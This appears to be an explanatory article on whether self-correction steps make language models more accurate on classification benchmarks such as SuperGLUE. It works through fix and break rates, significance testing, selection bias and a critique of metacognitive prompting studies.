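# Does a self-correction step make language models more accurate on classification benchmarks?

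## What a self-correction step is, and the tests it is measured on

In a self-correction step, a language model reviews its own first answer and keeps or changes it before the final answer is scored. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to give a plausible reply to a written instruction, called the prompt. The first reply is often wrong, and since the model can take its own reply as input, an obvious remedy is to ask it to look again. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, traces the idea to the way people solve problems, by finding a first solution, getting feedback on it and revising it.

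The effect of a self-correction step is easiest to measure on a classification benchmark, a set of test items whose answers come from a short fixed list of labels, such as yes and no. Each item has one answer before the step and one after it, and each answer is either right or wrong. First-pass accuracy is the share of right answers before the step, and second-pass accuracy is the share after it. A flip is any change of answer between the two passes, whether it corrects a mistake or introduces one.

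### Three forms of the step

The form of self-correction that takes the least compute uses a single prompt. The model is instructed to write a preliminary answer, check it and then write a final answer, all in one reply. The drawback is that the preliminary answer may differ from the model's answer to the question alone, because the model has already seen the request for a check.

A second turn avoids this, because the model answers the question before it sees any request for a review. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used two versions of this procedure in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. In the two-step version, the model sees the question again with its previous answer and writes a revised one. The three-step version adds a critique, which the model writes before the revision and uses to guide it. They reserved the three-step version for harder reasoning questions, where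 they expected a written critique to expose specific gaps.

In the trained form, developers adjust the model or add a component to it before the test, so that it is already trained to revise its answers. Communications of the ACM gives the example of SCoRe, a two-stage method from Google DeepMind that uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

An example from *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) can illustrate the sequence. The text is a one-sentence news report that lung cancer has killed Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, at the age of 44. The model must decide whether "Christopher Reeve had an accident" follows from the text. Suppose it answers yes. This is an easy mistake to make, because Reeve did have a famous riding accident and the model's training text very probably covers it. The model is then prompted to check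 its answer against the text alone. It writes that the text mentions a death and a widow but no accident, and changes its answer to no. Only this final answer, which is correct, is scored.

The same review might also lead a model that began with the right answer to bring up the riding accident and switch to an incorrect yes. A self-correction step therefore has a fix rate, the share of wrong answers it corrects, and a break rate, the share of right answers it makes wrong.

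Ryo Kamoi of Penn State University told Communications of the ACM that the bottleneck in self-correction is detecting the error. When a task has only two labels, detecting the error is enough to correct it, because only one other label remains.

### Where the feedback comes from

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave the name intrinsic self-correction to review without any external or human feedback. The model has only the question, its own answer and what it learned in training. External feedback is information about the answer from outside the model. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists code executors, search engines, Wikipedia, human comments and stronger models as sources of external feedback. A search result that exposes a false date is useful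 feedback that a product could use, but it does not show that the model could have found the mistake alone.

Oracle labels are a more troublesome kind of outside information. They are the true answers, which the experimenter uses to decide when the model should revise or stop revising. A working system has no such labels, since if it did, it would not need the model. On two-label tasks, asking the model to revise only its wrong answers also reveals the right ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes/no items right, and the experimenter asks for a revision only on the 20 it got wrong. A model that always flips its answer when asked will reach 100% without any insight into its errors. Even tossing a coin on those 20 items would raise the score to about 90%. Without the answer key, the coin toss would have to apply to all 100 items, and the score would fall to about 50%. Much of the dispute over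 intrinsic self-correction began when Huang and colleagues found that existing techniques lowered reasoning accuracy once the oracle labels were removed.

### What a comparison must hold constant

To measure what the self-correction step contributes, an experimenter needs an ablation, which compares a system with and without one component. Both runs must use the same model version, test items, wording and worked examples in the first prompt, rule for reading a label out of the reply, and sampling settings. Stav and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's replies, to zero and used the model's first answer as the baseline.

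Measuring the effect of a self-correction step by removing it is simple when the step is a second turn. When one prompt asks for both the answer and the review, removing the review instructions also changes what the model reads before its first answer, so the experimenter is comparing two prompts rather than two stages of one run. Training a model to correct itself raises a similar difficulty, because it can improve the first answer as well as the revision. The fair test compares the trained model with self-correction on and off.

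A careless first prompt produces poor first answers, and a review prompt with better instructions will then raise the score because of those instructions rather than the review itself. Kamoi and colleagues classify published methods as fair or unfair by whether the first answers were the best the model could give.

A three-step review calls the model three times, while asking the question directly calls it once. The extra calls could be used in other ways. Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Self-consistency means sampling several independent answers and taking the most common one. A compute-matched baseline gives a method like these, without self-correction, the same number of calls or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the review. Huang and colleagues compared self-correction with such a baseline at an equal number of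 responses, and self-correction performed worse.

### Five tasks from SuperGLUE

Several of the classification tasks in this research come from SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English-language tasks, five of which matter most here. Wang and colleagues published it after models had overtaken non-expert people on its predecessor, GLUE. They looked for tasks that were beyond the systems of 2019 but most college-educated English speakers could solve.

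The task in the Reeve example is Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a text. CommitmentBank (CB) is a similar task with three labels, for entailment, contradiction and neither. It focuses on how far a speaker is committed to a clause inside a longer sentence. In one item, a speaker asks a companion whether they are setting a trend. The hypothesis is that they are setting a trend, and the right label is "unknown" (neither), because the speaker only asks whether this is true.

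The Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) tests coreference, which means working out which person or thing a pronoun stands for. In one example, Mark told Pete many lies about himself, Pete put them in his book, and the next sentence is "He should have been more truthful." The model must decide whether "He" refers to Pete. It does not, but grammar alone cannot settle this. In Word-in-Context (WiC), the model must decide whether a word has the same sense in two short texts. For example, "board" has different senses in "Room and board" and "He nailed boards across the windows."

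BoolQ consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. For example, one question is whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product, and it is clear from the passage that the Coca-Cola Company bottles it.

| Task | Labels | Even guessing | Always the most frequent label | Development items | Test items | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
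| RTE | 2 | 50% | 50.3% | 278 | 3,000 (printed as 300) | 93.6% |
| CB | 3 | 33% | 48.4% | 57 | 250 | 98.9% |
| WSC | 2 | 50% | 65.1% | 104 | 146 | 100% |
| WiC | 2 | 50% | 50.0% | 638 | 1,400 | 80.0% |
| BoolQ | 2 | 50% | 62.3% | 3,270 | 3,245 | 89.0% |

The figures come from Wang and colleagues and are all for accuracy, with one correction to the number of RTE test items. Wang and colleagues give 300, but *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,000. The larger number must be closer to correct, because the public leaderboard includes RTE scores such as 94.1%, which no whole number of right answers out of 300 can produce.

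Guessing can score above 50% on some tests. On WSC, a program that always gives the same label scores 65.1%, slightly more than the 64.3% scored by BERT, a strong model of 2019. The development sets also differ greatly in size, so one item changes the score by 1.8 percentage points on CB, about one point on WSC and 0.03 points on BoolQ. Outsiders need the labels to count which answers a review fixed and which it broke, so they have to use the development sets, even the small ones. The test labels are private, and outsiders can only get test scores from the leaderboard, with a limit of six submissions a month.

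### How much is left to correct

Models trained on these tasks passed the human average years ago. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution*, by Zhong, Ding and colleagues, reproduces the October 2022 leaderboard, on which their own system averaged 91.3 over all eight tasks, against 89.8 for people. A self-correction step usually works on a general model given only a prompt. Xu and colleagues provide a useful 2025 reference for that case, having run Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash once per task with chain of thought and no worked examples.

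| Task | Best of five leading systems, October 2022 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 | Approximate errors left in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 96.0% | 91.3% | 261 of 3,000 |
| CB | 99.2% | 92.0% | 20 of 250 |
| WSC | 98.6% | 94.5% | 8 of 146 |
| WiC | 77.7% | 71.6% | 398 of 1,400 |
| BoolQ | 92.4% | 88.8% | 363 of 3,245 |

Newer models are not much more accurate than this on RTE. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight models on its development set, seven of them with reasoning switched off. Accuracy ranged from 80.1% for GPT-4o, the oldest of the commercial models, to 91.3% for Qwen3.8-27B. Grok 4.7, which always reasons before it answers, scored 88.8%. The best model got 253 of the 277 items right and 24 wrong. A self-correction step that fixed a third of its errors and made one in fifty of its right answers wrong would gain about three items,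 or one percentage point.

Some of the remaining errors may be due to problems with the test items. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also wrote new entailment items that no model could have seen, and kept only those on which human raters agreed with the intended label. All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the items written without giveaway wording. This is only weak evidence, because the new items are easier than those in older benchmarks.

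Comparing BoolQ scores requires checking the format each study used. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the questions as true-or-false trivia, without the passages. That version tests recall, and a model reviewing its answer has no passage to check it against.

WiC seems to offer by far the most room for improvement, with more than a quarter of Gemini's answers wrong, but it is doubtful how much of that room is real. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, mostly older ones, on 1,185 new pairs in the same style. They averaged 67.7% when they answered directly. Annotators then examined 140 of the errors that models had made with chain of thought, and judged the model correct in 76 of them. Most of these items had a single annotator, who saw the model's explanation before judging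 it, which may have tilted the verdicts in the model's favour. Still, if anything like half of the "errors" are defensible readings, a review that raised the score on them would be fitting the model's answers to where the dataset draws the line between senses. The study also gives a reason to expect trouble from further deliberation. Chain of thought lowered the average on the new pairs slightly, to 66.8%. On a second set with broader sense distinctions, the models already answered "different" too often, and a prompt to look more closely at two uses of a word is quite likely to make them find another difference.

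## When a second pass raises accuracy, and when a gain can be told from noise

Three numbers fix the accuracy of a second pass: the first-pass accuracy *a*, the break rate *b* and the fix rate *f*. The answers that are right after the review are those that were right and survived it, a share *a*(1 − *b*) of all items, plus those that were wrong and got fixed, a share (1 − *a*)*f*. So

second-pass accuracy = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

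Subtracting *a* gives the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*, so the step helps only if (1 − *a*)*f* exceeds *ab*. This follows from counting and requires no theory of how models behave, so it holds exactly for any set of items that an experimenter scores twice by the same rule.

Suppose a model answers 498 of 600 items correctly, which is 83%. With a break rate of 4%, a second pass loses about 20 of the 498 correct answers. With a fix rate of 20%, it corrects about 20 of the 102 wrong ones. Accuracy stays about the same even though the fix rate is five times the break rate, and the user pays for a second call.

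### The fix rate needed to break even

The condition can also be written as *f* > *b* × *a*/(1 − *a*). Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the multiplier *a*/(1 − *a*) climbs steeply, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, even fixing every error would not offset a break rate above one in nineteen, because there are too few errors.

| First-pass accuracy | Multiplier | Fix rate needed if 2% of right answers break | Fix rate needed if 4% break |
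|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| 83% | 4.9 | 9.8% | 19.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 18% | 36% |
| 95% | 19 | 38% | 76% |
| 98% | 49 | 98% | impossible |

If the second pass corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 4% of correct ones, as in the example, it would raise accuracy by 3.2 points for a model that starts at 70% and lower it by 2.8 points for one that starts at 95%. A paper that finds a benefit with a weak model and a paper that finds harm with a strong one may therefore have measured the same reviewing behaviour.

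Setting the gain to zero and solving for *a* gives the break-even accuracy, *f*/(*f* + *b*), which is 83.3% in the example. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives the same expression for the accuracy on a single question after many rounds of review, if the model sees only its latest answer each time. If the rates stay constant over a whole benchmark, further rounds move accuracy towards 83.3%, whether it starts above or below that level. The rates would probably change, though, since the errors that remain after several reviews are likely to be the hardest to fix.

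On a task with two labels, flipping a wrong answer always corrects it, so whether a second pass raises accuracy depends only on how well the model detects its errors. At a starting accuracy of *a*, the share of wrong answers it flips must be more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the share of right answers it flips. At 83% accuracy, that is about five times. A model that flips answers at random loses accuracy whenever it starts above 50%. If it starts at 83% and flips a tenth of its answers, it loses 6.6 points.

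When there are more than two labels, a model can notice that its answer is wrong and still switch to another wrong answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) documents this on MalAlgoQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. Five models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, yet accuracy hardly changed. Even when oracle labels guided the revision, two of the models fixed only about 17% of their wrong answers, about half the 33% that a random re-guess would fix.

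### Confidence level and critique score

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known published form of this accounting. Its "confidence level" is the probability that a right answer stays right (1 − *b*), and its "critique score" is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right (*f*). Second-pass accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by *a* and 1 − *a*.

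For open models on classification tasks, they estimated both numbers from the model's probabilities instead of counting flips. A language model assigns a probability to every next word, so they took the probabilities of the permitted labels and rescaled them to add to one. The probability of the correct label is then the probability that the first answer is right. Next, they gave the model the correct label as its earlier answer, asked the question again, and read off the probability that it would keep that label. For the critique score, they did the same with each wrong label and averaged the probabilities of switching to the correct one, giving more weight to the wrong labels that the model was more likely to give.

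The printed formula for that average should divide by the total probability of the wrong labels, but doesn't. If a model gives the wrong label on a yes/no item with probability 0.2 and would correct it half the time, the printed formula gives 0.1 instead of 0.5. This seems to be an error only in the write-up, because one of their specially trained models has a critique score of 98.9% on BoolQ. The printed formula could give that score only if the model were almost certain of every wrong answer it gave.

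The method provides information about correcting errors from every item, including those the model would normally get right. However, the model often reviews an answer it would not have given, and has no chain of thought to look back on. For the commercial models, whose label probabilities were not available, Yang and colleagues sampled three answers per question, on at most 500 questions per dataset.

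One study tested eleven models, all from 2024 or earlier, on six datasets, using a review step that simply asked the question again. Three of the datasets have fixed answers: BoolQ, the exam questions of MMLU and the everyday-knowledge questions of CommonsenseQA. Across the 33 combinations of model and task on these three, accuracy rose in 24, fell in seven and stayed level in two, and the median change was a gain of one percentage point. Confidence levels were mostly high and critique scores mostly low, though critique scores within BoolQ ranged from 1.2% to 58.8%.

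A high fix rate does not guarantee a gain in accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 Turbo started at 85.0% and fixed 52.9% of its errors, but it also changed 18.3% of its right answers to wrong ones and finished at 77.4%. Qwen2.5-72B started at nearly the same accuracy, 85.5%, and fixed only 18.0% of its errors, but it changed only 1.6% of its right answers to wrong ones and finished at 86.7%. GPT-4 Turbo also lost accuracy on the other two classification tasks.

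The largest gain, 10.4 points for Qwen2.5-72B on BoolQ, is somewhat suspect because poor first answers are easy to improve. The model's first-pass accuracy was 65.5%, barely above the 62.3% from always answering yes, and four of the other models started below 62.3%.

Prompts that fixed more wrong answers mostly kept fewer right ones. With Llama3-8B on BoolQ, the neutral repetition kept 86.0% of right answers and fixed 29.8% of wrong ones. A prompt suggesting that the answer was probably correct kept 96.1% and fixed 8.9%. "Are you sure?", with a request to reconsider, kept 54.6% and fixed 62.3%. Given the model's first-pass accuracy of 62.3%, these rates give second-pass accuracies of 64.8%, 63.2% and 57.5%. The sceptical prompt fixed about twice as many errors as the neutral one, but it lowered accuracy because it lost more right answers than it fixed wrong ones.

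Yang and colleagues also propose a single score for comparing models that start from different accuracies. It places second-pass accuracy on a scale from *a*² to 2*a* − *a*², where *a* is first-pass accuracy and the midpoint means no change. The scale assumes that the chance of a right second answer after a right first one is at least *a*. Their "Are you sure?" result on BoolQ breaks that assumption, because this chance was 54.6% while *a* was 62.3%. Comparing the two underlying rates is therefore safer.

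### How far chance can move a score

The median gain in that study, one percentage point, is small enough to be due to chance. The test items are a sample of possible questions, and a different sample would have given a different score. The standard error measures how much scores typically vary between samples. For an accuracy *a* on *n* items, it is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it with every score. A score of 83% on 600 items has a standard error of 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 83% ± 3 points.

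Many SuperGLUE tasks are smaller than that. The table uses the set sizes from Wang and colleagues, with the RTE test set corrected to 3,000. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracies as typical first-pass scores.

| Task | Accuracy assumed | One development item | Standard error, development set | One test item | Standard error, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 92.0% | 1.75 points | 3.6 points | 0.40 points | 1.7 points |
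| WSC | 94.5% | 0.96 points | 2.2 points | 0.68 points | 1.9 points |
| RTE | 91.3% | 0.36 points | 1.7 points | 0.03 points | 0.5 points |
| WiC | 71.6% | 0.16 points | 1.8 points | 0.07 points | 1.2 points |

On the smallest sets, even these figures are too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 items and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. A model that gets all 57 CB development items right has a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is more reliable near 0% and 100% and gives that model a range of 93.7% to 100%.

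Randomness in the model's replies adds further noise. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the published gap between two models. Setting the temperature to zero, as Stav and colleagues did, mostly removes this variation, but the score still depends on which items are in the test. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to steady a score, because this can make the model consistently choose a label it only slightly prefers, which increases the differences between items. Averaging several runs is safer. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points for single runs and 1 to 2 points with averaging.

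### Scoring the same items twice

A review is scored on the same 600 items as the first pass, so the sample's difficulty affects both scores alike and cancels out of the difference. Most items are right both times or wrong both times, and only the items the review fixes or breaks change the score. The standard error of the difference is therefore smaller than it would be with two separate samples of 600 items, where it would be about 2.1 points.

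McNemar's test uses only those two counts, fixes and breaks. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items. If the review made no difference to accuracy overall, fixes and breaks would be equally likely, and the test statistic, (fixes − breaks)² / (fixes + breaks), would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time.

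In the earlier example of 600 items, 498 answers were right at first. If the review fixes 27 answers and breaks 12, accuracy rises by 15 items, from 83.0% to 85.5%. The statistic is 15²/39, or 5.8, and the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance (the p-value) is about 0.016. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.5 to 4.5 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared 83.0% with 85.5% as if they came from different items would get a p-value of 0.23 and find no significant gain.

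Statistical significance depends on the number of flips as well as the size of the gain. If the review had fixed 60 answers and broken 45, the net gain would have been the same 15 items, but the statistic would be 15²/105, or 2.1, and the p-value 0.14.

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), Llama-3.1-70B fixed 122 BoolQ answers and broke 159, a loss of 1.1 points. Olmo-3.1-32B fixed 96 and broke 40, a gain of 1.7 points. The test statistics are 4.9 and 23.1, so the loss is narrowly significant and the gain is easily significant. Changes this small can be told from noise only because BoolQ has 3,270 development items.

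The formula is unreliable when few answers flip, so it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. Fixing five errors and breaking no right answers on the CB development set would raise accuracy by 8.8 points, but five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in sixteen (p = 0.06). The RTE step imagined earlier, which fixed about eight errors and broke about five right answers for a gain of one point, has a p-value of 0.58.

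An experimenter can estimate in advance how large a gain a test could detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) approximates the true gain that McNemar's test will detect 80% of the time as 2.8 times the square root of *d*/*n*, where *d* is the share of items that switch between right and wrong and *n* is the number of items. If a review switches 5% of items, the detectable gain is about 1.1 points on the BoolQ development set, 2.5 on WiC and 3.8 on RTE. The WSC and CB development sets are too small to reliably detect a gain from such a review, because the formula gives 6.1 and 8.3 points, and the review would gain only 5 points even if every switch were from wrong to right.

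Card and colleagues did similar calculations for the leading systems of 2020. On WNLI, a version of the Winograd task with about 150 test items, a new system had to be 5.3 points better for the difference to be detectable, but papers claimed an average improvement of 1.7 points. Card and colleagues also warn that small tests exaggerate the effects they do detect. If a review changes the answers to 14 of the 278 RTE items, fixes must outnumber breaks by at least eight to pass McNemar's test, which is a gain of 2.9 points. If the true gain is one point, every experiment that passes the test will overstate it by a factor of at least 2.9.

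### Choosing the best run

Researchers usually try more than one review prompt, and picking the best result overstates the gain. Suppose ten prompts have no real effect on accuracy, and each changes 5% of the answers on the RTE development set, with corrections and new errors equally likely. The measured gain from each prompt then has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the ten results are independent, the best will show a gain of about 2.1 points on average, and there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass the 5% significance test in the review's favour. Prompts applied to the same first answers tend to change the same doubtful ones, so the best result would be inflated by less than this, but still inflated.

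Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures it in a procedure close to this one. A model writes four new versions of an instruction, and the program keeps the version that scores best on 8 to 256 items. On held-out items, the chosen version's advantage shrank by about as much as expected from sampling noise. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the top scores on 14 leaderboards were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 new records set in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

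The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. Splitting CB's development set in two leaves only 28 items in each half, but the 250 labelled training items can be used to choose the prompt if the model has not been trained on them.

### What a report of a gain must contain

A paper should report at least the number of items in each of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, fixed and broken. A reader can work out everything above from these counts, but almost none of it from the two accuracies alone. A rise from 498 to 513 right answers out of 600 could come from 15 fixes and no breaks, which would be very strong evidence of a real gain, or from 102 fixes and 87 breaks, which would be almost none. Reitich ran into this problem with the results of Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 right answers on 200 arithmetic problems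 after reviewing them. From those totals, the model could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its original errors.

Researchers must also report how many prompts, runs and models they tried, including those that failed, and which items they used to choose among them. If they averaged over several runs, readers need each run's results, because ten answers to one question are not ten independent items.

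Finally, it must state how the researchers scored replies from which their program could not extract a label. Most studies count such a reply as wrong. If 20 of the 600 first replies are unreadable and 17 of them are readable and correct after the second pass, accuracy rises by 2.8 points, even though the model may not have changed any of its answers. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated these repairs from real changes of answer on arithmetic, mathematics and exam questions. In the 12 combinations of model and task where unreadable first answers were common, answers becoming readable or unreadable affected accuracy more than real changes of answer did. In a smaller check on two very large models, reviews appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from items where both answers were readable.

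A result of no change can also be misleading. Zhang found that one model's score on 1,319 arithmetic problems was the same before and after review, with no flips. The reviewer was supposed to reply "keep" or "change", but in 432 cases the program had recorded "keep" by default.

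## Metacognitive prompting on word sense, entailment and coreference

In psychology, metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, applied the idea in a prompt that takes a model through five stages, one of which is a review of its own first judgement. On tasks from SuperGLUE and its predecessor GLUE, accuracy was higher than with chain of thought in almost every case. The design does not show whether the review contributed to these gains, so the results are weaker evidence for self-correction on classification benchmarks than they first appear.

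### The five stages

The WiC prompt contains two sentences and a target word, and the question whether the word has the same meaning in both. The model must then follow five steps:

1. Comprehension: work out what the word means in each sentence.
2. Preliminary judgement: decide provisionally whether the meanings match.
3. Critical evaluation: assess that judgement critically, and reassess it if unsure.
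4. Decision: confirm a final answer and explain it.
5. Confidence: rate its confidence from 0 to 100% and give a reason for the rating.

The reply ends with a set sentence containing "True" or "False", and only this label counts towards accuracy.

The model receives all five instructions in one prompt, so this is the single-prompt form of self-correction. The model has to reassess its judgement only if it is unsure.

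Wang and Zhao illustrate the stages with two Quora questions, one about the most beautiful beaches in the world and one about the most beautiful beach. The task is to determine whether they are paraphrases. At the preliminary stage, the model identifies the difference between plural and singular. On review, it treats the difference as unimportant and classifies the questions as paraphrases.

The researchers ran each prompt with no worked examples (zero-shot) and with five (five-shot). People wrote the answers in the worked examples. In one for WiC, the review upholds the first judgement, that "go" has different senses in a washing machine that won't "go" and a day that "went well". A five-shot gain could come from the examples as much as from the instructions, so the zero-shot results are the better test of the instructions.

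### WiC and the other tasks in the published version

The conference version, Wang and Zhao (2024), covers four models of that time and ten datasets, with 600 sampled items per dataset. It gives these zero-shot accuracies on WiC:

| Model | Chain of thought | Metacognitive prompt | Gain | Approximate gain in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 75.2% | 78.8% | 3.6 points | 22 |
| PaLM 2 | 76.4% | 78.8% | 2.4 points | 14 |
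| GPT-3.5 | 76.9% | 78.4% | 1.5 points | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 83.6% | 1.6 points | 10 |

The item counts are approximate, and not only because of rounding. On 600 items, each right answer adds a sixth of a point to accuracy, so no whole number of right answers gives 76.4%, 76.9%, 78.4% or 83.6%. Perhaps Wang and Zhao averaged scores or scored a slightly different number of items.

GPT-4's gain is about as large as the standard error of a single score, which is 1.6 points at 82% on 600 items. If exactly one of the two prompts was right on 60 of the 600 items, a plausible number for two quite different prompts, Llama 2's gain would be significant under McNemar's test. PaLM 2's gain would fall just short of significance, and the gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would fall well short. With only 30 such items, PaLM 2's gain would also be significant, but those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still would not.

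The published scores are also the best of several runs, which inflates them somewhat. Most of this inflation cancels when the two prompts are compared, unless one had more runs or more variable results. The cancellation is probably incomplete, because longer replies can diverge at more points from run to run.

In the conference version, metacognitive prompting is also more accurate than chain of thought on BoolQ and on QNLI, in which the model decides whether a statement contains the answer to a question. The gains on legal labelling are larger. Legal texts have many possible labels, so having the model restate the text first may help there whether or not a review follows.

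Wang and Zhao also compared their prompt with self-consistency over ten samples. Their prompt was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin than over a single chain of thought. Ten samples almost certainly take more computation than one five-stage reply, so extra computation cannot explain the prompt's lead over self-consistency.

### Entailment and coreference in the first version

The results on RTE, CB and WSC come from the paper's first version, from August 2023. That version tested five models, including Vicuna, an open model that Wang and Zhao later dropped. They used the development sets, set the temperature to zero and averaged the zero-shot and five-shot scores. The table gives the mean accuracy over the five models. WNLI is the version of the Winograd task mentioned earlier, and in COPA the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event from two options.

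| Task | Development items | Chain of thought | Metacognitive prompt | Gain | Approximate gain in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 278 | 89.1% | 90.5% | 1.4 points | 4 |
| CB | 57 | 92.5% | 97.2% | 4.7 points | 3 |
| WSC | 104 | 75.8% | 79.4% | 3.6 points | 4 |
| WNLI | 71 | 80.8% | 83.8% | 3.0 points | 2 |
| COPA | 100 | 98.7% | 99.6% | 0.9 points | 1 |
| WiC | 638 | 78.1% | 79.8% | 1.7 points | 11 |

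The largest gains in percentage points are on some of the smallest sets. GPT-4's rise from 94.7% to 100% on CB is a difference of three items, and its rise from 88.0% to 91.4% on WSC is a difference of three or four. Even if four items changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, the p-value would be 0.125. Wang and Zhao report relative gains, which look larger. Their 4.8% improvement over chain of thought on WSC is 3.6 percentage points.

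Taken together, though, the results are hard to attribute to sampling error. Across nine classification tasks and five models, the metacognitive prompt beat chain of thought in 44 of 45 comparisons. In the other, GPT-4 on COPA, both prompts scored 100%. The comparisons are not independent, since all five models answered the same items, but the mean rose on all nine tasks, which would happen by chance once in 512 times. Either the prompt helped these models, or something in the procedure favoured it, such as adjusting its wording on the same development sets that supplied the scores.

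The conference version no longer includes RTE, CB, WSC, WNLI or COPA. Biomedical and legal datasets replaced much of the older selection, and this removed the smallest test sets and the most striking figures. WiC is in both versions, and the results agree closely. GPT-4 went from 82.2% to 83.9% in the first version and from 82.0% to 83.6% in the second. This is not much of a replication, because WiC has only 638 development items and a sample of 600 would include nearly all of them.

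### What the gains can be credited to

Neither version has an ablation that removes only the critical-evaluation stage. Both compare the whole five-stage prompt with chain of thought, which differs from it in several ways. The metacognitive prompt has the model restate the material, give a provisional answer, critically evaluate it, justify the final answer and rate its confidence. Any of the first four stages could raise accuracy. On WiC, most of the task is working out what the word means in each sentence before comparing the two, so the whole gain might come from that first stage rather than from the critical evaluation.

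The gains can therefore be credited to the prompt as a whole, with those models and items, but not to self-correction specifically. The missing experiment, which would be easy to run, is to delete the third instruction, keep the other four and run the same items again. A stricter version would replace the third instruction with one that calls for about as much writing but no review, such as a request to paraphrase the two sentences.

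Some of the missing information is in the model's replies, which include both a provisional and a final label. Counting the items on which the two differ would give the fix rate and the break rate. The provisional label is not quite what the model would have answered if the prompt hadn't asked for a review, but the count would at least show whether the review fixed more answers than it broke. In the first version of the paper, Wang and Zhao print two items on which the label changed, both for the worse, but give no totals.

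Later work has not filled the gap for these tasks. *Meta-R1* (2025) removes the stages of a metacognitive system one at a time. Accuracy falls each time, and it falls most without the stage that regulates reasoning as it happens. But the tests use mathematics problems, where a long solution gives the model more to review than a true-or-false label does.

Lee, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection*, moved the review into a second call. In the first call, the model works through a checklist of signs of sarcasm, such as implied meaning, pretence and tone. In the second, it reflects on that analysis and decides whether the remark is sarcastic. With GPT-4o, accuracy on a set of tweets was 86.7%, against 58.9% with chain of thought and 64.0% with a plain prompt. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 81.5%, slightly below the best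 rival prompt, and on television and film dialogue the plain prompt did better, by 74.8% to 72.6%. Lee and colleagues took the rival scores from another paper instead of running those prompts themselves. They also did not test the checklist without the reflection, so the checklist may well be what helped GPT-4o.

### An independent rerun

In *Knowing When to Critique*, Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran Wang and Zhao's published prompt on other tasks to compare it with their own system. The results varied much more than in the original experiments.

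With GPT-3.5, the prompt scored 67.0% on CREAK, a set of true-or-false claims, while four other multi-stage methods scored between 80.9% and 84.4%. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests for stereotypes with pairs of sentences, it scored 50.6%, and the same four methods scored between 69.7% and 76.9%. But on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, it scored 82.9%, tying for the best result of any method. With GPT-4o, the weakness largely disappeared. The prompt scored 87.0% on CREAK, 79.7% on CrowS-Pairs, and 93.8% on BBQ, where it was the best of the six methods tried with that model.

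Hou and colleagues give no plain or chain-of-thought score on these tasks, so it is unclear whether the prompt raised or lowered accuracy. Still, their results make it doubtful that the steady gains with GPT-3.5 in the original experiments carry over to other classification tasks. The gap between two models on CREAK was 20 points, compared with 5 to 7 for the other staged methods, which suggests that something went wrong with GPT-3.5 in particular. It may have changed right answers to wrong ones, or it may have failed to state a label that the scoring program could read.

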